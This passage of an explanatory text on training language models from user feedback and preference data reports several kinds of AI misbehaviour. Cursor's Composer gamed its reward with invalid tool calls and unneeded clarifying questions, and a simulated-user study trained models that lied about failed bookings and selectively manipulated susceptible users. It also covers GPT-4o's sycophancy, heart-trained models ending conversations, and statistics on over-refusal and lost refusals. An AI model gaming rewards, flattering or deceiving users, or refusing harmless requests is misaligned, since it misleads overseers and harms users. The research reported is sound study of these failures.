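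Choosing the best of ten answers from Gemini alone gave 61%, so much of the benefit does not require ten different models. Writing the preferences into the prompt worked about as well as choosing among the ten models, and for a single person it is probably a more practical first step than training an adapter.

These figures are predictions, and no real person judged the personalised answers. LMArena links few votes to the same visitor, so some apparent differences between people may be one person wanting different things on different days. Such day-to-day changes would make a lasting profile less useful. The 68% also depends heavily on a liking for links, which raise an answer's score in the statistical model whether or not they work. If links had no value, the figure would be 61%. Fradkin and colleagues tested prompting and choosing among answers, not fine-tuning, so personalised DPO might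 do better or worse.

Personalisation can also reduce accuracy. In the statistical model, an estimated 16% of users give no weight to accuracy, although this figure may partly reflect errors by the language model that judged accuracy. Training a system only on such a user's votes would not teach it to prefer a correct answer to a well-formatted wrong one.

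## Training on feedback from users in live products

A company that runs its own chatbot or code editor can keep training the model on users' reactions to its answers. Users accept, rate or complain about some of the answers, and the company turns those reactions into rewards or labels and trains the model on them. It then releases the updated model to the same users, whose next reactions depend on what the new model writes.

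### A loop with a simple signal

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion that the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor collects a huge number of reactions without asking users for their opinions.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

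$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore gets a higher reward on average by making no suggestion whenever the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion, among other things. Cursor's reinforcement learning method correctly estimates the best update only from suggestions that the current model made. So after each update, Cursor releases the new version, waits for programmers to react and trains again. Each step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

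The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accept about as many suggestions as before and see fewer unwanted ones. If the old acceptance rate were a hypothetical 30%, unwanted suggestions would have fallen from 70 to about 49 for every 100 suggestions the old model would have shown.

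Acceptance is only a rough measure of usefulness. GitHub originally optimised its Copilot assistant to maximise the acceptance rate, but the company's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many of the suggested characters programmers keep.

### How a loop differs from a file of pairs

A live product usually records a user's reaction to one answer, with no second answer to compare it with. A positive reaction may therefore be due to something other than the answer, such as an easy question or the user's good mood.

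The loop has a clear advantage over a fixed file, since users can react to a new fault as soon as they see it. But it also reinforces any new trick that gets good reactions. The updated model uses the trick more often, so the next batch of data contains more examples of it being rewarded.

Small effects can also accumulate over rounds. In the earlier example of a behaviour that people preferred by 55 votes to 45, the best policy at $\beta = 0.5$ raised its share of answers from 30% to 39%. If the developer then makes the updated model the new reference model and repeats the process with the same preferences, the share rises to 49%, 59%, 68% and, after the fifth round, 76%, the same as after a single round at $\beta = 0.1$. If the original model remained the reference, the share would stay at 39% after every round. A KL penalty therefore limits the total change only if the reference model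 stays fixed. The calculation assumes constant preferences, but users might tire of the behaviour.

Cursor runs a similar loop for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours, in which each new version must pass a set of tests before release. In an A/B test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

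Composer also learned to exploit the reward in two ways. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward could not penalise code that Composer hadn't written. The editing rate dropped until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

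Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to earn reward for bad behaviour with real users than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done. That holds only if users dislike the behaviour and their annoyance lowers the reward. Annoyance at the broken tool calls didn't affect the reward, because Cursor was throwing those examples away. In a chatbot, users may not dislike the behaviour.

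### Meta's training on heart reactions

People who use the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart to an answer, which Meta calls a Love Reaction, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts as a training signal partly because they correlated with continued use. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, while the same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds. This is only a correlation, and people who like a product may be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

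The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They then trained a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters on three rewards at once. The rewards for helpfulness and safety, both based on expert annotators' judgements, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the team varied the weight on predicted hearts from model to model. Users tried the resulting models in a live test with at least a million prompts for each.

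| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase means about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from about 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although many users will have sent several.

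The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Their length changed by at most 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The safety score fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. As a result, the trained models began to end conversations themselves. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times, and the model with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye each time. The reward model was given up to ten earlier turns, but that evidently wasn't enough to distinguish a welcome goodbye from an abrupt one. A preference pair would have compared two answers at the same point in the conversation,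 which should make this mistake less likely.

The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely reduced the second problem, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract it. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness, but they did not test this.

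Before this training, the reward model had been very good at comparing finished models. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But nobody had trained those versions to get hearts. A model trained against the score can raise it in ways that the earlier versions did not, as the goodbyes illustrate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

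OpenAI had a much more public failure with ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

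By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update was meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective, but that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, published on 2 May, explained the training in more detail.

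This training was reinforcement learning with several reward signals, not DPO. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this reward and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen even if the primary reward still counts against flattery. Suppose that a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a plain one on the primary reward and 0.5 higher on the thumbs reward. With the primary reward alone, training favours the plain answer. If the two rewards have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer's total is higher by

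$$0.6 \times (-0.3) + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.02$$

so training now favours flattery. The preference is slight, but reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference into a habit. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

OpenAI also hasn't published a test that isolates the thumbs reward. The update also changed memory and used fresher data, and each of these changes had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also says that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. The thumbs reward is a plausible cause, more so given Meta's experiment, but it may not have been the only one.

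It is also unclear how new the signal was. Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, was surprised that the company seemed to be using thumbs ratings this way for the first time, after collecting them for years. But OpenAI had said in its first explanation that it normally teaches its models to follow its principles partly by using thumbs ratings. The new step may have been to use them as a separate reward.

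### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but they were more concerned about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

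The A/B test was a weak check because it measured thumbs ratings, which the model had just been trained to improve, along with users' preferences between answers and how much they used the product. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, both training and the test favour a flattering model, so a good test result adds little evidence that the model has improved.

Later reporting suggests that the internal warnings were stronger than OpenAI's account implies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, according to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model but was overruled after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

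The newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show the effect of the April update alone, because it was available for only a few days and Hill and Valentino-DeVries date one of the first signs of trouble to March. That month, OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed the chatbot understood them as no person ever had.

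### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when they are hard to measure and the A/B test results look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try new versions early. It also planned to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. For training, it said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback, but it did not promise in either explanation to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

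Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) thought that eliminating sycophancy would require substantial changes to how developers train models. For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI kept reinforcement learning but added a reward signal that directly penalised sycophancy. It based this signal on sycophancy scores for the model's responses in conversations resembling real use. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5 System Card* that it made significant advances in minimising sycophancy.

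PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026, gives some of OpenAI's figures. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much the new reward contributed, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways. If the tests scored sycophancy much as the reward did, they could also miss the same forms of it.

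Sycophancy tests also didn't cover everything that had gone wrong. An update in October 2025 added tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour.

### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used language models to simulate users, because letting a chatbot learn to manipulate vulnerable people would be unethical. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave positive or negative ratings, and the researchers trained it on those ratings with KTO, the loss for single good or bad ratings. The updated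 model then produced the conversations for the next round.

The researchers built four kinds of situation in which a harmful answer could earn a good rating:

- A user who wants to do something self-destructive, such as use drugs, likes to hear encouragement.
- A user asks for a booking and can't see that the booking tool has failed.
- A user is undecided about a harmful action and will rate the model well after a good experience with it.
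- A user with strong political views likes agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The model encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded and agreed with extreme political views. KTO has no special method for finding new strategies, so the model found these through random variation in its answers. Versions of Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

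In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user rewarded the harmful answers, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore also tested the conversations about self-destructive wishes with populations in which only some users rewarded such answers. Even when only 2% of users did, the model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Such a small group matters because a model can raise its average reward by treating that group differently. Suppose that 98% of users rate good advice +1 and encouragement −1, while the other 2% do the reverse. Giving everybody good advice earns an average of 0.96, and giving everybody encouragement earns −0.96. A model that can tell the groups apart earns 1 by giving each group what it likes. That is only 0.04 more than good advice for all, but the extra reward comes entirely from the susceptible users. The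 other 98% still get good advice, so their ratings don't penalise the model for encouraging the rest.

The model could tell the groups apart because each simulated user came with background information. The susceptible users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, though the result also held without such direct hints. A real chatbot could get similar clues from a long conversation or from its memory of a user. Paid annotators usually give the model no such information, so they are harder to target individually. Ratings from a few users can also influence a shared model's behaviour, and Williams and colleagues note that some people may give ratings with that aim.

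Two obvious safeguards did not work reliably. Mixing ordinary safety data, including HH-RLHF, into each round of training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the model switched from lying about bookings to talking users out of making them, which the filter was less likely to catch.

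Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. General tests contain few or none of the cues that set off the behaviour. Adding safety data to the training improved the test scores but left much of the harmful behaviour in place.

The experiment shows that a model trained this way can learn to identify and exploit a small group of susceptible users. It doesn't show how often real people would reward such answers, because the researchers wrote the simulated users' instructions and chose situations where they expected trouble. They call the setup with undecided users unrealistic. Longer conversations did not make the problem worse, but training on them was unstable, so that result is weak evidence. The evidence from ChatGPT and Meta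 AI involves real users, but neither OpenAI nor Meta has published a test of whether its model treated a susceptible minority differently.

### Complaints in ordinary conversations

Users can't explain what was right or wrong with an answer by clicking a thumb or a heart, but they sometimes do so in their next message, as when they point out a mistake or ask for a label on a chart. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such messages in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Later in long conversations, more than half of the users' messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

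Finding this feedback automatically is hard. When GPT-4o-mini labelled whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. Praise was also an unreliable sign of a good answer. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users were praising the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were no more common among criticised answers, so most complaints had other causes.

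The researchers tested several ways of training on the feedback. One method, KTO, used praised answers as good examples and criticised answers as bad ones. The others used supervised fine-tuning on new answers from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the conversations. The table gives the results for Vicuna 7B on the benchmarks MT-Bench, which has short questions written by researchers, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users.

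| Training | MT-Bench (LMSYS data) | MT-Bench (WildChat data) | WildBench (LMSYS data) | WildBench (WildChat data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 6.09 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| KTO on praise and criticism | 6.09 | 6.15 | 21.3 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.37 | 6.19 | 28.9 | 28.7 |
| New answers to prompts whose first answer drew criticism | 6.53 | 6.38 | 28.7 | 28.0 |
| Answers revised to address the criticism | 6.68 | 6.86 | 24.5 | 23.4 |

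KTO barely changed Vicuna's performance on MT-Bench and made it worse on WildBench, but it improved a second model, Mistral 7B, on all four tests. The praised and criticised answers came from other models, so this tested training on old logs, not a live loop in which a model gets feedback on its own answers.

Training on the content of users' complaints raised scores on MT-Bench but lowered them on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench prompts already contain clear instructions, and that training on revised answers teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following those instructions. One user who asked for a pasta recipe later complained that it should be vegan. A model trained to answer the original request with a vegan recipe would serve that user better, but it would be less helpful to most other people.

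That example comes from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), which tries to separate such personal wishes from criticism that applies to everyone. A language model judged that 47.9% of the complaints in the paper's data should change the answer for all users. A person checked 165 of these judgements and found 86% of them correct. More than half of the complaints may therefore be useful for personalisation but misleading as training data for a shared model.

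They nevertheless argue that complaints are more useful than earlier work suggests. To test this, they added errors to good answers to 500 difficult prompts, for example by swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. Language models then tried to improve the answers with and without simulated feedback that pointed to the error. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it, while the much smaller Qwen3 8B fixed 77.9% and 42.7%. In a test with real complaints, Gemini addressed the problem in 89% of answers when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't, and Qwen did so in 53% and 26%.

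Another language model judged the two revisions without seeing the feedback, and it often failed to choose the one that fixed the problem. In 205 cases where Gemini revised an answer with an inserted error, only the version written with feedback fixed the error. The judge chose that version just 54.6% of the time. With real complaints, it chose the version written with feedback in 34% of such cases, but this figure is less reliable because human checks agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on whether a revision had solved the problem.

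The experiment tested revisions of individual answers, and nobody trained a model on them. The result still matters to developers who want to turn complaints into preference pairs, with the original answer as rejected and the revision as chosen. If they use a language model to check the pairs, it may discard or reverse those in which the user noticed a mistake that the model cannot detect.

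## Effects on refusals

Preference training can make a model refuse more requests or fewer, depending mainly on which answer is marked as better when one refuses and the other complies. Several widely used open datasets contain pairs in which the chosen answer complies with a harmful request, although their developers did not intend to teach this. Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of two similar refusals also made models refuse less, so the choice of preferred answer is not the only influence.

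### Measuring refusals

A safety test needs to measure at least how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones (over-refusal, or false refusal), because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first measure. Tests of over-refusal, such as XSTest and OKTest, use harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, like where to shoot a good photo.

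A model that refuses nearly all harmful requests can also refuse many harmless ones. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. The model complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench test, but also with only 39% of the harmless questions in XSTest.

Researchers usually have another language model classify the answers, because searching for phrases such as "I can't help" is unreliable. A model may open with a disclaimer and then do what the user asked, or it may leave out the harmful part without explicitly refusing. Kim and Kim count a partial or overly cautious answer to a harmless question as a failure to comply. Other researchers count harmful answers instead of refusals. This method catches harmful answers that open with a disclaimer, but it doesn't show whether a safe answer was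 a flat refusal or something more useful.

Suppose a model refuses whenever a request looks dangerous enough. Training can move this threshold, which raises or lowers refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. Training can also make the model better at telling the two kinds of request apart, so that it refuses more of the harmful ones and fewer of the harmless ones. A check that looks only for harmful output, like OpenAI's check on customers' tuned models, can't distinguish this improvement from a general increase in refusals.

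### Lost refusals in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri (2026) compared checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B from before and after DPO in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a study from the AI interpretability company Goodfire. Both checkpoints refused plain harmful requests, but when a request also contained an unrelated, harmless instruction, the DPO model often complied while the earlier checkpoint still refused. For one such request, the share of harmful answers rose from 0% to 95%. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

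To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. They first generated 8,000 harmful prompts and kept the 150 for which the model gave harmful answers only after DPO and only with the extra instruction. They then took three steps:

1. For each of the 150 prompts, they took an answer from before DPO and one from after it. They ran both through the earlier checkpoint, averaged the activations over each answer, and subtracted the first average from the second. The mean of these 150 differences is the *probe*, a direction that represents the change in behaviour.
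2. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they ran both answers through the same checkpoint and subtracted the rejected answer's average activations from the chosen answer's.
3. They ranked the pairs by cosine similarity with the probe, which is 1 for two differences in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites.

If activations had only two numbers and the probe were (3, 4), a pair with a difference of (2, 1) would have a similarity of $10/(5 \times 2.24)$, or 0.89, so training on it should encourage the new behaviour. A pair with a difference of (−1, −2) would score −0.98, so training on it should discourage the behaviour. A pair with a difference of (4, −3) would score 0, perhaps because its answers differ only in formatting. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the scores in the OLMo 2 data ranged from −0.63 to 0.59.

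In the five highest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with an explicit or demeaning request and the rejected answer declined. The five lowest-ranked pairs had the opposite pattern, and some of the chosen refusals were excessive, such as one that declined to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. Training on the file therefore taught the model both to refuse and to comply, sometimes wrongly in each direction. GPT-4o had graded answers from a pool of 20 models, and the highest-graded answer became the chosen one. A grader that gives credit for following instructions could easily rank compliance above a justified refusal.

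Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data, repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint and tested the resulting model on 120 requests from real users' conversations, with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with an answer from any of four models | 84% |

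They take the success of swapping as a sign that many of the pairs were mislabelled. But swapping turns pairs that favour compliance into pairs that favour refusal, which should reduce harmful answers whether or not the original labels were mistakes, so its success is weaker evidence of mislabelling than it looks. It does show how much the labels matter, because training on the same prompts and answers can raise or lower the refusal rate depending on which answers are marked as preferred.

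Two of the repairs, filtering and swapping, slightly increased over-refusal, and swapping also slightly lowered the GSM8K score. Removing four models' answers did not noticeably change the GSM8K score, but if the 20 models had contributed equally, it would have discarded about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% for filtering.

Ranking the whole dataset with the probe cost about $30 in computing time. A gradient-based method cost about $320, and using GPT-5-mini to score every answer for toxicity cost $500. Both alternatives did worse than the probe when the team removed 30,000 pairs, but better when it removed the smallest number tested. The probe's main limitation is that someone must first notice the unwanted behaviour in a model that has finished training.

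### Predicting the loss in Dolci

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, another Goodfire project, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to find such problems before training. They analysed Dolci, OLMo 3's set of about 260,000 preference pairs, with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Movva and colleagues used to describe what voters reward.

The method first groups pairs of answers by topic, ignoring which answer is chosen. Two pairs about violence can therefore be in the same group even if the chosen answer refuses in one and complies in the other. Within each group, it then measures which features appear more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones, and compares the result with the rest of the dataset. Features that appear more often in chosen answers should become more common after DPO.

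These predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in measured changes between groups of features ($R^2$ of 0.9). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, with an $R^2$ of 0.58. The team measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, so the figures are weaker evidence of how a model will respond to unfamiliar requests.

One prediction was that DPO would make models comply with unsafe requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the work, explains that many of the preference pairs responsible for this present a harmful request as fiction, with a chosen answer that plays along and a rejected answer that refuses. Part of Dolci comes from delta learning, which does not check whether the stronger model should have complied. Some of these pairs may have got their labels this way, though neither account tests this.

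Bhalla and colleagues confirmed the loss in four models. They trained three on Dolci and the fourth, Tülu 3 70B, on its own preference data. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful answers on a set of safety tests, then the percentage of harmless requests the model complied with. The last two columns show the best result from two repairs.

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | DPO on filtered pairs | DPO with reward shaping |
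|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 / 88.8 | 21.7 / 98.8 | 15.6 / 96.0 | 4.0 / 84.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0 / 89.6 | 13.2 / 98.0 | 5.8 / 93.2 | 1.4 / 80.4 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 90.0 | 14.3 / 100.0 | 5.1 / 97.6 | 3.4 / 96.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4 / 88.4 | 19.7 / 97.6 | 5.0 / 94.0 | 0.3 / 85.6 |

Ordinary DPO increased harmful answers in every model, but it also raised every model's compliance with harmless requests by 8 to 10 percentage points. Both changes look largely like the result of a shift in the threshold for refusing. DPO also raised average accuracy on general benchmarks by 3 to 12 points, so a developer who skipped it would give up a lot.

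### Two repairs and their costs

Both repairs start from a *refusal direction*. To find it, Bhalla and colleagues took the model before DPO and subtracted its average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones. An answer gets a high refusal score if its activations point strongly in that direction.

Filtering removes the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer's refusal score exceeds the chosen answer's by the most. Reward shaping keeps all the pairs but changes the loss to

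$$-\log \sigma\big(m + \lambda (s_w - s_l)\big)$$

where $m$ is the usual DPO margin, $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the refusal scores of the chosen and rejected answers, and $\lambda$ is a negative number.

Suppose $\lambda$ is −2, a refusal scores 1, compliance scores −1, and training is just starting, so $m$ is 0. If the chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses, the added term is $-2 \times (-1 - 1) = 4$. The pair's weight in the update drops from 0.5 to 0.02, so it has almost no effect on training. If the chosen answer refuses and the rejected one complies, the added term is −4 and the weight rises to 0.98. Reward shaping therefore suppresses pairs that train the model to comply, as filtering does, but it also nearly doubles the initial effect of pairs that train it to refuse.

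Neither repair lowered average accuracy by more than a point compared with ordinary DPO. The larger drawback was over-refusal. Bhalla and colleagues prefer reward shaping, which produced the fewest harmful answers, but it made three of the four models comply with fewer harmless requests than before DPO. With filtering, all four models did better on both measures than before DPO, although Llama's rate of harmful answers barely changed. For a developer who cares about both kinds of mistake, filtering looks like the better default. Reward shaping could come closer to matching it with a weaker setting, since the figures for the two smaller models use the strongest value of $\lambda$ tested.

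A third repair, *activation steering*, was less reliable. The first version added a push towards compliance to the model's activations while it trained on some of the chosen answers, so that the weights would have to learn a stronger tendency to refuse. In Tülu 3 70B, this reduced harmful answers only from 19.7% to 17.9%. It also made the refusal direction less effective for steering the model later, as if the model had learned to bypass the intervention. The second version, which added a push towards refusal on the rejected answers, reduced harmful answers to 8.8%, because it weakened the training incentive to lower the probability of refusing in general.

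By contrast, the original refusal direction controlled refusals about as well after ordinary DPO as before it. DPO on these data apparently changed when the models refuse but not the mechanism they use to refuse.

Filtering also failed on an odd cluster of pairs in Dolci that request a crude and very specific kind of fan fiction. In these pairs, the chosen answer writes the scene and the rejected answer politely declines. On a seven-part rating of how fully the answers contained the genre's typical elements, the average rose from 3.26 before DPO to 3.87 after it. When the team removed the cluster, which made up 0.3% of the pairs, the average after DPO was 3.91. The team found many more examples in the data for supervised fine-tuning, so DPO on other pairs may have strengthened a behaviour the model already had. Similarly, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on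 the Alignment Forum, reports that removing traced examples from OLMo's supervised data had very little effect on most of the behaviours tested.

In a post of 9 September, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026), which made Dolci, agreed that preference training had improved OLMo's general abilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, and that some Dolci pairs were partly responsible. It presented Goodfire's work as an argument for releasing data and checkpoints, without which Goodfire could not have traced the cause. The post does not announce a corrected version of Dolci.

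### How much of the loss comes from the pairs

Further training can weaken refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested supervised fine-tuning on harmless datasets. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, weakened refusals in all 21 runs on seven chat models, and compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 percentage points. Most single-task datasets changed compliance by only a few points. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

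Some of the loss after DPO could therefore be a general effect of more training, and a small difference between two single runs is weak evidence. But a general effect can't explain most of the result for Dolci and Tülu 3, because the filtered runs used 95% of the same pairs and still produced fewer harmful answers than the models had given before DPO.

### What happens with users' votes

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 13% win rate of refusals on LMArena corresponds to a reward gap of $\log(0.87/0.13)$, or about 1.9. If the same gap applied to harmful requests and a model refused 90% of them at first, the best policy would refuse 57% at $\beta = 1$ and 17% at $\beta = 0.5$.

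Measured drops in refusals vary but can be much smaller. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports DPO on Chatbot Arena preferences, with three runs for each starting model. In one model, refusals fell by 1.6 percentage points on AdvBench, 10.2 on BeaverTails and 15.5 on the unsafe questions in XSTest. Training usually stops well short of the best policy, and few Chatbot Arena votes involve a choice between refusing and answering.

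The requests for harmful help in AdvBench are quite blunt, so a loss of refusals may show up there last. A developer who tested this model only on AdvBench after training it on votes would have seen almost no change, while the XSTest questions showed a substantial one.

The starting model also affects how much refusals fall. In the same experiment, a second model's last stretch of pre-training used safety data instead of the general web text used for the first. After DPO on the same votes, its refusals fell by an average of 6.8 points across the three tests, compared with 9.1 for the first model, so the earlier safety data gave some protection but did not prevent the decline.

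Neither result shows what these voters would want from a product that everyone uses. Some visitors to a comparison site are probably testing how far a model will go, and voting for an unsafe answer has no consequences for them. DPO trains on these votes in the same way as any others.

### Teaching a model when to refuse

Developers also use preference pairs to improve refusals. The simplest pair consists of a harmful request with a refusal marked as chosen and a compliant answer marked as rejected. If every pair looks like this, the model might learn to refuse in general, so the dataset also needs harmless requests with a helpful answer marked as chosen.

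Who writes the refusals used in training can also matter. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two sources for a small language model. In one version, people wrote the chosen refusals. In the other, the model wrote them itself after being instructed to refuse. The human-written refusals were improbable under the model, and training on them inflated the overall refusal rate and made the model lose other abilities. Training on its own refusals taught it to decline unsafe requests without these side effects. The report gives no rates for this comparison, but the result makes sense, because training on answers in an unfamiliar style has to change a lot besides the decision to refuse.

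*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports a case in which DPO reduced over-refusal. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, a West African language. The model then refused every harmful prompt in the test, but also 40.5% of the harmless ones. After DPO, it still refused every harmful prompt, but only 11.0% of the harmless ones.

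This is consistent with the model getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, since it refused fewer harmless requests while still refusing every harmful one. The reason is less clear. The researchers point out that DPO widens the gap between a preferred refusal and a rejected compliant answer, which explains why the model kept refusing harmful requests but not why it began to accept harmless ones. DPO may also have partly undone the supervised stage. The untuned model had a similarly low rate of over-refusal, and the researchers found that DPO, unlike supervised training, did not teach the model to refuse in fluent Hausa.

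Kim and Kim's work suggests another way to reduce over-refusal, though they tested it only with supervised fine-tuning. They split each refusal in the training data into a stock phrase, such as an apology, and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. Training a Llama model on only the explanations instead of both parts raised compliance with the harmless XSTest questions from 39% to 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on AdvBench and rose from 2% to 6% on a second test.

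Their explanation is that a stock phrase is the same for every harmful request, so the model learns to connect it with alarming words instead of the request's meaning. This is supported by the finding that explanations naming the specific danger worked better than generic ones, with 80% compliance on XSTest compared with 66% for generic explanations. The same could happen in DPO if hundreds of chosen answers begin with an identical apology, but none of these studies tested this.

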